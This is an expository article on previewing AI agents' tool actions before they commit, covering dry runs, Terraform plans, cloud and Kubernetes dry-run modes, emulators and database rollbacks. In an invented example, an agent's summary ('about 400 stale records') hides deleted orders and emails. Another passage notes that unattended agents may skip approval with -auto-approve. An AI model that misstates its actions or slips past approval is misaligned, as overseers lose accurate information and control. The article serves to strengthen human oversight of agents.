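# Previewing what an AI agent's actions will do before they take effect

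## What a preview is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell that runs commands, a database connection, or a web service that sends mail or moves money. The model only produces text. A surrounding program executes the tool calls in that text and returns the results to the model, which then picks its next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. Many calls also have side effects, which are changes beyond the result the agent wanted. For example, a build command that produces a program may also rewrite a settings file.

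A preview is any account of an action's effects that exists before those effects become real. The step at which they become real is the commit. The approver, which need not be a person, decides whether the commit may happen. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, manual mode in the coding agent Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network access, while in auto mode a second model reviews actions. One way to get a preview is a dry run, which means running the command in a mode meant to report its effects without causing them.

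In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all the students disliked how the agent handled an email task because it sent the message without showing it to them first. They were happy to let it search files uninterrupted. With coding agents, the harm can be harder to see and repair. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. Checking the finished code doesn't catch everything, because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who said they carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often let some kind of action through without looking at it closely.

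### From make -n to coding agents

Dry runs are decades older than agents. Make, a Unix tool that rebuilds the out-of-date parts of a program, has a `-n` option that prints the commands it would issue without executing them. Feldman (1986), in *Make*, recommended this option for finding out what make would do. The user must still work out what effects the commands would have.

Even with `-n`, make runs some lines, according to its GNU manual, including those that begin with a plus sign and those through which make calls itself. A user on the program's mailing list complained about this and asked for a `--guaranteed-real-dry-run`. The printed output did not distinguish the lines make had run from the others, and only an error message about a missing program revealed that any had run. Dorey (2009), in *RE: make --guaranteed-real-dry-run*, replied that such an option would ignore the wishes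 of whoever had marked those lines to run regardless. As a last resort, Dorey suggested strace, which records the requests a program makes to the operating system.

Other tools list effects. In a dry run, the file-copying program rsync can itemize every file it would change or delete. According to the rsync manual, this list should exactly match the one from the real run that follows, and any difference is a bug unless deliberate trickery or a failed system call caused it. Transfer statistics can differ because a dry run sends no file data. The manual advises a dry run before using `--delete`, which deletes destination files that are missing from the source.

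The package installer apt-get has a simulation mode with weaker guarantees. The simulation takes no lock, so according to the APT manual the system could change while it runs, and an ordinary user may be unable to read all of the configuration, which distorts the result. The simulation prints a warning, quoted in a comment on a bug report by Sricharoenchai, *apt-get -s should not lock /var/lib/dpkg/lock*: "don't depend on the relevance to the real current situation!" Locking would not have helped much, because apt-get releases the lock when the simulation ends and the system can change before the real command runs. For this reason, Kalnischkies (2015), in *disable locking even for root in --simulate*, turned locking off for administrators too.

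Infrastructure tools such as Terraform later made the plan a separate step, and coding agents have borrowed the word. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan. Edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in sessions that allow users to bypass permission checks. The plan is a model-written preview, not a computed list of the files that will change. Ordinary approval prompts are even closer to `make -n`, because they also show commands. Zhong and colleagues listed uninformative prompts as a cause of 31 of their 290 reports. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

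### When a preview is faithful

The rsync standard can be made general with a little notation. Let s0 be the state of the system when the preview runs and s1 its state just before the commit. "State" covers everything the outcome depends on, including the clock. Let a be the previewed action and a' the action the agent finally carries out. The real system is a function f, so that f(a, s) is the state that results from doing a in state s. The preview has its own model of the system, g, which might be a test database, a simulator or a language model's guess. Finally, write Δ(s, t) for the list of changes that turn state s into state t, and w for a filter that keeps only the changes the preview watches. Then:

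Preview's report: R = w(Δ(s0, g(a, s0)))

Effects of the commit: E = Δ(s1, f(a', s1))

A preview is faithful if R = E. The definition compares changes rather than end states because other people keep using the system between the preview and the commit. If a stranger places an order in that time, s1 will differ from s0, but that doesn't make the preview wrong. Under a weaker condition, R = w(E), the preview correctly reports every change it watches for and leaves out the rest. The rsync promise meets only this weaker condition, since it covers only the itemized list.

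Changing R into E one part at a time reveals four sources of error. Replacing g with f reveals a wrong model of the system. Replacing s0 with s1 reveals state drift, which security writing calls a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Replacing a with a' reveals a changed action, and removing the filter w reveals effects nobody recorded. The approver may never see R itself, only a screen or a sentence based on it, so a display that misstates the recorded effects is a fifth source of error.

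If none of the five occurs, the preview shows the approver what the commit will do. The preview can still be right when some of them occur, because two errors can cancel out, and a change of state may not affect anything the action depends on.

### An invented example: deleting inactive customers

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customers who have been inactive for a year. The agent writes a query that deletes every customer whose last login is more than a year old, and tries it on a test copy of the database. The preview counts deleted rows in every table and lists 412, all of them customers. The agent reports "about 400 stale records", and the approver agrees.

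Before the commit, nine of the 412 customers log in. The agent also rewrites the query to include customers with no login date, whom the original skipped because a comparison with null is never true in SQL. There are 57 of these customers. Sales staff opened their accounts recently, and none of them has placed an order yet.

Deleting customers from the production database has two more unexpected effects. A trigger, which is a routine the database runs automatically when a row is deleted, emails each deleted customer to say that the account is closed. A foreign-key rule, which controls what happens to orders that point to a deleted customer, deletes those orders as well. The rule in the test copy keeps the orders and only blanks the customer field.

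| | Customers deleted | Orders deleted | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary shown to the approver | "about 400" | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Preview on the test copy | 412 | 0 | not recorded |
| Same query, same moment, in production | 412 | 1,204 | 412 |
| Same query at the time of commit | 403 | 1,173 | 403 |
| Rewritten query at the time of commit | 460 | 1,173 | 460 |

The wrong model causes the most harm here, and the error can't be detected from the number of customers. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models predict the results of tool calls, isolates this kind of error. The language model receives the tool's code and the recorded state before the call, then predicts the changes. The benchmark compares this prediction with the changes the tool actually made when it ran. Because every prediction starts from the recorded state, drift can't affect the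 results, and one mistake doesn't carry over into the next question.

Drift, by contrast, does no harm in this case. The query checks login dates again at commit, so it correctly keeps the nine returning customers. If the agent had instead saved the 412 customer numbers and deleted exactly those, the preview's customer count would have been accurate, but nine active customers would have been deleted. A preview is faithful if it matches the commit, whether or not the outcome is good.

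*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tests simulated infrastructure operations under disturbances such as a stale read or a timeout after commit. Each condition has a hazardous version and a benign version that shows the same outward signs of change, so a guard that cancels whenever something has changed will stop good actions as well as bad ones. Ignoring changes is also risky, especially where an adversary can cause them. In the blockchain tests in *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026), a guard that only simulated transactions in advance missed all 50 attacks that altered the state between check and execution.

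The rewritten query includes 57 more customers, whom nobody approved for deletion. This error looks the easiest to prevent, because software can compare two versions of an action. *Coarse Intent, Fine Physics* (2026) describes a robot-planning agent that commits a plan by running the snapshot it previewed most recently. Any later edits to the plan file have no effect until the agent previews them.

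Fixing the action does not prevent drift, however. Shu (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*. Shu's "state" is narrower than s and covers mainly who may do what under which policy and approval. In 4,403 of the experiment's cases, a change after approval had made the commit invalid. Checking only at approval time let all of them through. Holding the agent only to the approved action let through 60.5%, and holding only the authorization state fixed let through 39.0%. Requiring both stopped every invalid commit and none of the 5,899 valid ones.

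That clean result depended on the mechanism recording everything that could go wrong. On an outside test suite, whose attacks also broke conditions that Shu's mechanism did not track, it let 25% of the attacks take effect. The preview in the example misses the 460 emails for the same reason, since it counts deleted rows and does not check outgoing mail. It would miss them even if the test copy matched production exactly. Tracking more kinds of effects would help, or at least stating which kinds the preview does not cover. *Cordon* (2026) applies an agent's changes to a shadow view before promoting them to the real workspace, and it offers ordinary rollback only for local state its engine can mediate. When a tool acts through some other channel, Cordon either blocks the action or records that it crossed the boundary.

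The summary's number is acceptable, and happens to be closer to the 403 than to the 412, but its wording is worse. It calls customers "records", and it calls them "stale" as if that were a property of the data rather than the agent's judgement. An approver who reads this phrase has no reason to ask about orders or emails. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the actual tool and recipient as recorded by a monitor, rather than the agent's paraphrase, and marking where evidence is missing.

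### What runs, and where

Preview techniques differ in what they run and where they run it, and these differences largely determine which errors each technique is prone to.

Some previews come from running the real system in a planning mode, as with rsync's dry run and Terraform's plan. The program that will later do the work also computes the preview, so the preview and the real run can share much of their code. The preview can still become outdated any time after it is produced, and its accuracy depends on how well the developers wrote the planning mode.

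Other previews actually run the action on an isolated copy. CAPER, the system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), saves a snapshot of the container in which an agent works, runs the proposed shell command there, and gives the approver a report of what happened. CAPER keeps the container's new state if the approver allows the command and restores the old one otherwise. Because the command runs only once, the action can't change between preview and execution, and the preview of its effects inside the container doesn't rely on a model that could be wrong. Restoring the snapshot can't recall data that has left the container, so CAPER disables outbound network access and reports attempted connections instead.

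A third group replaces the services around the agent with mocks, which answer as the real services would but don't do their work. The simulator in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) sends an agent's tool calls to a simulated persona, which has no database and makes up a reply in the right form that is consistent with the conversation so far. This can show how an agent behaves when it gets plausible answers, but it is poor evidence of what the real tool would have changed. *Screen Before You Serve* leaves testing the tools to other methods.

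In shadow mode, the agent receives real requests, and the operators record its decisions without carrying them out. This removes the need for artificial test data. But the record contains only decisions, so somebody still has to work out what consequences they would have had.

The last option is to run nothing and let a model predict the result. In an example from *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a web agent about to click "Purchase" first gets a prediction of the next page, and changes its plan if the predicted page shows an error or an unintended charge. Here g is a learned guess, so the main risk is that the model of the system is wrong, and the agent may be unable to tell whether the guess is good until it clicks.

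## Plan and dry-run modes in infrastructure and cloud tools

With infrastructure as code, engineers describe the servers, networks, databases and permissions they want in text files, and a tool works out which calls to the cloud provider's API are needed and makes them. Agents can do much of this work because the files are ordinary text. But a one-line edit can delete a database, so most of these tools offer a preview. The best known is the plan in HashiCorp's Terraform.

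### How Terraform makes a plan

Terraform keeps a state file that links each entry in the configuration to a real object, such as a server with a particular ID. Plug-ins called providers communicate with each cloud.

The `terraform plan` command first reads the configuration and its input variables. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it then reads the current settings of the objects in the state file, because someone may have changed them since the last run. Users can skip this refresh with `-refresh=false` to save time, at the risk of an incomplete or incorrect plan. Even a full refresh covers only objects in the state file, so it misses a server that somebody created by hand and never recorded there.

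Next, Terraform compares the refreshed record with the configuration and proposes changes that would make the two match. The provider determines whether Terraform can change an object in place or has to replace it. The plan prints "(known after apply)" for values that don't exist yet. phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command* gives assigned IP addresses and generated IDs as examples. If another resource uses such a value, its entry gets a placeholder too. Planning doesn't carry out the proposed changes, but a configuration can make it run outside programs, which may have effects of their own.

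Suppose a company asks an agent to encrypt its customer database. The agent changes one setting from false to true and runs the plan. This invented output is slightly abridged:

```
  # aws_db_instance.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
      ~ address           = "customers.c1x2.rds.amazonaws.com" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
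        # (46 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # aws_route53_record.customers_db will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_route53_record" "customers_db" {
      ~ records = [
          - "customers.c1x2.rds.amazonaws.com",
        ] -> (known after apply)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means Terraform will destroy the database and then create a replacement. The `address` line has a placeholder because AWS, Amazon's cloud service, assigns the address when it creates the new database. The `storage_encrypted` line shows the change that forces the replacement, since AWS can't switch on encryption for an existing database of this type.

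Terraform's plan omits attributes that stay the same. In this example, one of the 46 omitted attributes makes AWS skip the final backup when it deletes the database. The setting had no effect until now because it applies only when the database is deleted.

The second entry is a DNS record, which lets other programs find the database by name. The symbol `~` means an update in place, and the new value is a placeholder because it depends on the new database's address. The replacement appears in the last line as one addition and one destruction. An approver who sees only this line can't tell that both refer to the customer database.

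Terraform will make every change in the list as described, but the new database will be empty. The plan doesn't show this because Terraform tracks a database's settings, not its rows. Another plan run after the apply would show no remaining changes. An engineer who read the `-/+` correctly would instead take a snapshot, make an encrypted copy of it and restore the database from that copy. Terraform can be configured to create the replacement before destroying the original, but the two databases would need different names and the new one would still be empty.

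### What a saved plan fixes

By default, `terraform plan` produces only a forecast, which HashiCorp calls a speculative plan. If an agent shows someone this output and then runs `terraform apply`, Terraform makes a new plan and normally asks for approval before carrying it out. An unattended agent may have disabled that prompt with `-auto-approve`, in which case nobody reads the new plan.

To avoid this, the agent can save the plan with `-out` and pass the file to `terraform apply`. Terraform then makes only the changes in the plan, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*. The file holds the full configuration, the planned values and the options, including input variables, so later edits to the configuration don't affect what is applied. It also holds any passwords in readable form, even those that Terraform hides on screen, so attaching it to a review request could expose them.

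When the values for a plan's placeholders become available during the apply, Terraform has the provider plan the affected resource again and stops if the result contradicts the saved plan. A placeholder can turn into any suitable value, but known values must stay the same, and an update can't become a replacement.

Terraform rejects a saved plan as stale if the state file has changed since the plan was made. It checks this by comparing a serial number stored with the plan to the one in the current state file. This detects changes from another completed Terraform run, but not changes someone made directly in the cloud, because those don't alter the state file.

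In a demonstration in HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*, the user saves a plan to upload a file to a storage bucket, deletes the bucket with another tool, and then applies the plan. Terraform accepts the plan, but the upload fails because the bucket no longer exists. Deleting the bucket at least causes an error. If a colleague had instead edited a setting that the plan was about to update, applying the plan could overwrite the edit without an error.

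A fresh plan would have found that the bucket was missing and proposed creating it again. Whether that is the right change depends on why someone deleted the bucket. By default, Terraform treats the configuration as correct and undoes changes made elsewhere, including an emergency fix that an engineer made by hand during an outage. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) instead has agents update the code to match changes people made outside it.

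### What other dry runs check

CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, previews a deployment with a change set. An ordinary change set compares the new template with the last one deployed, not with the live resources, so it doesn't show that someone has opened a firewall port by hand. In November 2025 AWS added drift-aware change sets, which also compare the live resources and can show that a deployment would close that port. Change sets mark whether each modified resource needs replacing, and the mark can be "conditional" when this depends on a value that isn't available yet. When CloudFormation replaces a resource, it usually creates the new one before deleting the old one, so the customer database in the example would survive a failed creation.

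Azure's what-if operation compares a template with the live resources, and some of the differences it reports aren't real. Azure fills in default values for many properties that a template omits. What-if may list these properties as deletions, although the deployment would leave them unchanged. It also can't resolve expressions that look up a value from another resource, so it compares the text of the expression with the current value and reports a change every time. Microsoft calls such results noise. Unlike the missing rows above, these are false positives, and an approver who has repeatedly dismissed the same false deletion may well dismiss a real one.

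Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines, has two dry-run modes. With `--dry-run=client`, the command-line tool prints the object it would send and doesn't submit it. With `--dry-run=server`, the cluster puts the request through its usual permission checks, fills in defaults and validates the result, but doesn't store it. Some requests also trigger admission webhooks, which are outside services that check or alter requests. The cluster rejects a server-side dry run if a webhook it would have to call might have side effects.

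Even in server-side mode, a dry run stops before most of the work begins. Kubernetes starts containers in response to stored objects, and a dry run doesn't store any. A request to run an image that doesn't exist will pass, because no machine tries to download the image.

Dry runs work particularly poorly when one step depends on an earlier one. If a file creates a namespace, a named section of a Kubernetes cluster, and then puts an application in it, a server-side dry run can reject the application because the namespace doesn't exist yet. Ansible, which configures machines by running a list of tasks, has the same problem in check mode. If one task installs a web server and the next starts it, the second may fail because check mode didn't actually install the server. Terraform's placeholders let it plan dependent steps together, which avoids many of these false alarms.

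Check mode also depends on support from each Ansible module, the code behind a task. Modules that support it inspect the machine and report what they would change, while the rest do nothing and report nothing, which looks much like having nothing to change. Authors can also mark a task to run for real during check mode, much as a plus sign does for a command in make.

The narrowest preview here is the `DryRun` parameter in EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. It checks only whether the caller has permission for one request. If so, AWS returns an error named `DryRunOperation`, with a message beginning "Request would have succeeded". That wording is too strong, since AWS may still lack a free machine of the requested size. An agent could also see the error and wrongly conclude that the check failed.

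| Preview | What it executes | What it validates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | Reads recorded objects and computes changes | Configuration and any rules built into the provider | Rules only the API enforces, quotas, objects outside the state file |
| CloudFormation change set | Compares the new template with the last deployed one | Template and some common causes of failure | Changes made by hand, quotas, permission to make the changes |
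| Drift-aware change set | Also compares live resources | As above | Quotas, permissions, drift in unsupported resource types |
| Azure what-if | Predicts the deployed settings and compares them with live ones | Template and, by default, permissions and resource definitions | Values available only during deployment |
| Kubernetes client-side | Prints the object the tool would send | Basic form of the object | The cluster's permission and admission checks |
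| Kubernetes server-side | Processes the request without storing the object | Permissions, object format, admission rules | Everything the stored object would set in motion |
| Ansible check mode | Inspects machines through modules that support it | Whether each machine already has the requested settings | Unsupported modules, results of earlier tasks |
| EC2 `DryRun` | Checks one request without performing it | Permission | Capacity, quotas and the effects of the request |

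### Why a clean plan can fail

Many rules exist only in the provider's API, and planning doesn't check them. In 2024 users of Genesys Cloud, a call-centre platform, complained about this on its developer forum. In *Plan not performing same validations as Apply*, jmakacek (2024) described a plan that would remove a recorded prompt. Genesys Cloud rejected the deletion during the apply because other objects depended on the prompt. Another user's plan added an entry to a library that already held the maximum of 200. John Carnell, a director at Genesys, replied that planning only reads the existing record and compares it, so the company has no validation mechanism to hook into.

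A provider can include some of the API's rules in its own planning code. Scalr's *Debugging opentofu apply Failures*, a guide to the Terraform fork OpenTofu, warns that these checks may be missing or disagree with the API. It also points out that a quota can run out, or someone can take a name, between the plan and the apply. Better planning checks wouldn't prevent failures caused by such changes.

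Timing can cause failures even when nobody else changes the system. Large cloud services are often eventually consistent, meaning a change takes a while to reach every part of them. AWS may confirm that it has created a role, which is an identity with a set of permissions, while another AWS service still can't find it. The plan has the steps in the right order, but it can't show how long to wait between them. Running the apply again a minute later often works.

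A failed apply may already have changed something. Terraform records the changes it made, though sometimes not all of them, and exits without rolling them back. HashiCorp's *Invalid inline policy causes aws iam role to not be tracked* describes a configuration that creates a role with an inline policy, which is a permissions document stored inside the role. AWS creates the role before checking the policy. If AWS rejects the policy, the role exists but is missing from Terraform's state file, so the next run tries to create it again and fails because the name is taken. CloudFormation normally returns to the previous version after a failed update, but the rollback can also fail.

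It is worse if the deletion succeeds and the creation fails. *The Terraform Plan Validation Gap That Caused a Production Outage* (John, 2026) describes such a case. Someone adds permissions to the inline policy of a role used by an API gateway, which passes requests on to a company's other services. The plan shows no problem. Terraform deletes the old policy and sends the new one, which is 2,891 bytes long, and AWS rejects it because it exceeds a limit of 2,048. The gateway now has no permissions, and production goes down. John, a cloud engineer, reports reproducing this in a test environment and seeing it in community reports, but doesn't name an incident.

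The 2,048-character limit is wrong for a role. AWS's published quotas set that limit for a user's inline policies, while a role's may total 10,240 characters, not counting white space. The new policy would have fitted unless the role's other inline policies already took up more than 7,349 characters. Changing a policy's text also doesn't require deleting the old version, because AWS's *PutRolePolicy* call can update an existing policy. Terraform does, however, replace a policy to rename it.

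The account of the outage is therefore doubtful, but the same sequence can happen to any resource that Terraform destroys before creating its replacement. John suggests having a program check the plan against known limits before anyone approves it. This makes sense because the plan often contains a policy's full text, while the source files contain only the parts used to assemble it. But the sample rule in the post shows how easily such a check can go wrong. It applies the 2,048-character limit to roles, so it would block valid policies. It also measures each policy separately, so it would accept six 2,000-character policies on the same role, even though together they exceed the real limit. And if part of a policy is still a placeholder, the rule can't measure its final length.

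### How often agents' plans work

An agent can also use the plan as a test, correcting its configuration until the plan succeeds. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) measured how well this works on 186 AWS tasks. Each configuration went through `terraform validate`, which checks syntax and resource definitions, and then `terraform plan`. Finally, rules written for each task checked whether the configuration did what was requested.

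| Model and method | Failed validation | Failed planning | Planned, but failed the task's rules | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 |
| GPT-4o with documentation, one attempt | 27 | 19 | 9 | 131 |
| GPT-4o, up to three corrections | 8 | 7 | 14 | 157 |
| GPT-4o, corrections and sight of the rules | 1 | 9 | 3 | 173 |

For GPT-5.4, 28 of the 144 configurations that produced a plan, or 19%, didn't meet the request as the rules defined it. Correcting errors helped GPT-4o overall but raised the number of failures at the last check from 9 to 14. Jouini attributes the increase to configurations that had previously failed too early to reach that check. Letting the model read the rules brought the number down to 3, which suggests that many requests hadn't mentioned everything the rules required. A human approver has an advantage here because they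 may notice that a plan is missing something the request didn't mention.

Most corrections worked quickly or not at all. GPT-4o passed 83% of tasks within two attempts, while 16% used all four. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B often invented settings. Terraform's error would reject the invented name without supplying the right one, so the model had little new information for its next attempt.

Other studies find that many AI-written changes fail at the planning stage. In *TerraProbe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 96 repairs for security problems in Terraform files. Of these, 87 passed validation but only 38 produced a plan. A security scanner no longer found the original problem in 80 of the repaired files, so a team that relied on the scanner alone would have accepted many repairs that Terraform couldn't plan.

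A plan can fail even when the infrastructure design is sound. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), 346 of 413 planning failures occurred because nobody supplied a value for a variable the configuration declared. A person running the command could often have typed it in. This affects comparisons between models. In 510 attempts each, GPT-5.4 produced 318 plans and CodeLlama 13B produced 124, because GPT-5.4 wrote far more valid configurations. However, only 73% of GPT-5.4's valid configurations led to a plan, compared with 94% of CodeLlama's.

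None of these experiments applied the plans. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) uses "deployability" to mean passing initialization, validation and planning. At first, 90% of its configurations passed all three, and 97–99% did after one round of repair. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) tests the templates that agents' code generates but doesn't deploy them, because deploying cloud infrastructure can be slow and expensive.

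*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) presents IaCGen, a system that tests CloudFormation templates by deploying them. IaCGen checks a template's format and then its schema, tries a live deployment, and gives any errors back to the model. In one example, a template that refers to an outdated machine image passes the static checks, and the error appears only when AWS tries to start the machine. According to Jouini, this feedback improved deployment substantially over as many as 25 attempts. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) adds that the templates' security and their fit to what the user wanted remained far lower.

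IaCGen goes straight from the schema check to deployment, so its results can't show how many failures a change set would have caught. The Terraform studies include plans but no deployments. So none of this work measures how often an agent's clean plan fails when applied, which is what an approver would most want to know. A 97% pass rate at planning is only an upper limit on the share that would deploy unchanged.

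Infrastructure can also fail after it is deployed. *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (2025) found infrastructure that looked correct but failed later checks. In one case, the wait before AWS began health checks was too short for a group of servers to start, which led to unintended restarts. Every setting was valid, and a plan would have shown the waiting time without marking it as a problem.

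### Cloud emulators

A cloud emulator is a program that accepts the same API calls as the real cloud and imitates its replies. An agent can apply its configuration to the emulator first, which tests more than planning does and costs almost nothing. This approach depends on the emulator rejecting the same calls that the real cloud would reject.

Existing emulators often don't match the real cloud service. In *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined LocalStack, which they consider the most mature emulator, and Moto, the software behind it. LocalStack partly covered 95 of more than 240 AWS services. In a sample of services, Moto supported 236 of 731 API calls. LocalStack also let users delete a private network that still had an internet gateway attached, which AWS refuses. The Genesys prompt failed for the same kind of reason, so an emulator with this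 flaw would miss an error that planning also misses.

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose having a language model build the emulator from the cloud's documentation. The model describes each resource as a state machine, which lists the resource's stored values, the operations that can change them, and the conditions for each operation. For example, a user might be able to delete a public IP address only if it is not attached to a network interface. Ordinary software then executes these descriptions. The prototype covered all 45 calls of AWS's Network Firewall service, of which Moto covered 5. The prototype matched AWS's responses in 11 of 12 test sequences, compared with 3 for an emulator that the same model wrote directly as code. Twelve sequences are too few to establish a reliable error rate. Because documentation leaves things out, the proposal also includes repeatedly comparing the emulator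 with the real cloud, but the reported results did not yet use this step.

Alchemy's *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (2026) describes that kind of comparison in use. Alchemy has a test suite that it normally runs against AWS. Agents run the same tests against an emulator called Floci and fix the emulator wherever a test fails. They may not loosen a test to make it pass. One test required a function to send its first bytes before it had finished running, but Floci sent nothing until the end, so the agents corrected it. This makes the emulator accurate for whatever the tests cover, but an agent's configuration may well do something they don't cover.

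Emulators also let agents experiment without touching real accounts. Quarkus, a software project, reports that one company gives each of its agents a separate copy of the emulator Floci, with no real cloud credentials and with data that disappears when the session ends. In research, using an emulator makes results harder to interpret. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses LocalStack in place of AWS, so a successful deployment in its benchmark means that LocalStack accepted the configuration, which doesn't guarantee that AWS would.

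*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) tests configurations in LocalStack, then in short-lived cloud accounts. The second step is slower and costs money, but it checks them against the provider's real API. However, a new account has its own quotas and none of the production account's existing resources, so testing there wouldn't reveal that a library is already full or that another object depends on the one the agent wants to delete.

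## Previewing database writes and schema migrations

A database transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. In SQL, `BEGIN` opens a transaction, `COMMIT` makes its changes permanent and `ROLLBACK` discards them. Until the commit, other connections normally can't see the changes, but the connection that made them can. An agent can therefore run a statement on the real data, look at the result and roll back the transaction. It can also run the change on a copy of the database, or read the statements a migration tool has generated without running them.

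### Running a change and rolling it back

Suppose a shop asks an agent to raise the price of everything under $100 by 10%. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the preview could look like this (the data are invented):

```
BEGIN;

UPDATE products
SET price = price * 1.10
WHERE price < 100
RETURNING id, name, old.price AS before, new.price AS after;

 id |      name      | before | after
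----+----------------+--------+--------
 17 | Desk lamp      |  40.00 |  44.00
 23 | Kettle         |  95.00 | 104.50
 31 | Gift card      |  50.00 |  55.00
 58 | Extension lead |   8.00 |   8.80
(4 rows)

UPDATE 4

ROLLBACK;
```

The `RETURNING` clause returns the rows the update changed. According to PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows*, it can show both the old and the new content of each row. Crunchy Data's *Postgres 18* describes this as new in version 18. On older versions, the agent has to select the rows before updating them to see the old content.

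The shop has four products under $100, so the row count looks right. The mistake appears only in the values, where a gift card worth $50 now costs $55. If the update changed 40,000 rows, nobody would read the whole list, and a sample of ten might not include a gift card. The agent could instead report the number of rows and the range of price changes for each type of product, which would give gift cards their own line.

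`RETURNING` covers only the table that the statement names. Its output includes changes that triggers make to the updated rows before the database stores them. The agent can find changes to other tables by counting rows in related tables before it rolls back. In the earlier example of the inactive customers, the counts would have revealed the 1,204 deleted orders, because a trial in production uses production's foreign-key rule.

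Later statements in a transaction also work on the results of earlier ones, so an agent can preview a migration that adds a column and then fills it. Ansible's check mode often fails on such dependent steps. If the second step goes wrong, the agent can return to a savepoint, a marker set partway through the transaction, and retry that step.

The method is dangerous if the transaction isn't open when the update runs. PostgreSQL's *BEGIN* explains that, by default, each statement runs in its own transaction and commits when it succeeds. If the agent's database tool opens a new connection for every call, the connection that ran `BEGIN` has closed by the time the update runs. The update commits immediately, and the `ROLLBACK` produces only a warning that no transaction is in progress. If the agent overlooks the warning and runs the update again after approval, the lamp's price will rise a second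 time, to $48.40. The kettle will stay at $104.50, because it no longer costs less than $100. Sending all the statements over one connection prevents this, provided the client library doesn't add commits of its own. Putting `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` in front of the update can't replace the transaction, because that command also executes the update.

A trial can also succeed where the real run would fail. PostgreSQL lets designers postpone checking some constraints until commit, so that a transaction can break a rule temporarily and repair it before committing. A trial that ends in a rollback never reaches those checks. The agent can force them to run before the rollback with `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE`.

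After a good trial, it is usually better to roll back and run the statement again after approval, although the data may have changed by then. The agent could instead leave the transaction open while it waits for approval and then commit, which would make exactly the changes in the preview. But the database would keep the updated rows locked until the transaction ended, so a sale that had to update the kettle's stock level in the same row would wait until the approver answered.

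### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback undoes changes to rows, but some effects of the trial remain.

Databases often number new rows with a sequence, which is a counter shared by many connections. Crunchy Data's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, says that a number taken by a transaction doesn't become available again if the transaction fails. If it did, every other connection would have to wait to learn whether the number was free. The resulting gaps are usually harmless, but they can be a problem if an accountant expects invoice numbers to be unbroken.

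Resetting the counter is worse, because `setval` takes effect for everyone immediately and a rollback doesn't reverse it. Suppose an agent rehearses a fresh import of a customer table by deleting the rows, setting the counter back to 1, loading the file and rolling back. The rollback restores the old customers but not the counter's old value. The next person to sign up may get a number that already belongs to someone, in which case the database rejects the new row.

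A rollback also can't reverse calls to outside systems. If the trigger in the inactive-customers example contacts the mail server directly, rehearsing the deletion in production would email 412 people that their accounts were closed, even though the rollback would restore the accounts. It is safer for the trigger to add each message to a table and for a separate program to send mail from that table. The program can't read the messages until the transaction commits, so a rollback removes them before they are sent.

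Previewing a schema change in a transaction and rolling it back can still block other users while the transaction is open. The PostgreSQL manual lists `DROP TABLE`, `TRUNCATE` and many forms of `ALTER TABLE` among the commands that take an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock, which blocks even ordinary reads of the table and is normally held until the transaction ends. A language model may take thirty seconds to read the output of one of these commands and choose its next call, and if the transaction is still open, nobody else can use the table during that time. A script that runs the statement, records the result and rolls back without waiting for the model would hold the lock much more briefly.

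MySQL and Oracle don't allow this kind of trial for schema changes, because statements such as `ALTER TABLE` commit automatically, along with any earlier changes in the same transaction. An agent that updated the prices, added a column and then issued `ROLLBACK` would find both changes still there. PostgreSQL can roll back most schema changes, but a few commands, such as `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, can't run inside a transaction. That command builds an index without blocking writes, so a careful engineer would choose it for a busy table.

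### Running a change on a branch

Running the trial on a copy keeps its locks and counter changes out of production. Copying a large database in full is slow and expensive, so several products offer branches, which start out sharing all their data with the original. When either one changes, the system stores the changed part separately, a technique called copy-on-write. The agent connects to the branch as it would to any database, runs the change, compares the result with the original, and deletes the branch.

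Xata, which sells database branches, calculates in *Every AI agent needs a database it can break* that 50 branches of a one-terabyte database take about 1.05 terabytes in total if each changes 0.1% of the data, compared with 50 terabytes for full copies. Branches would save much less storage if a migration rewrote a whole table.

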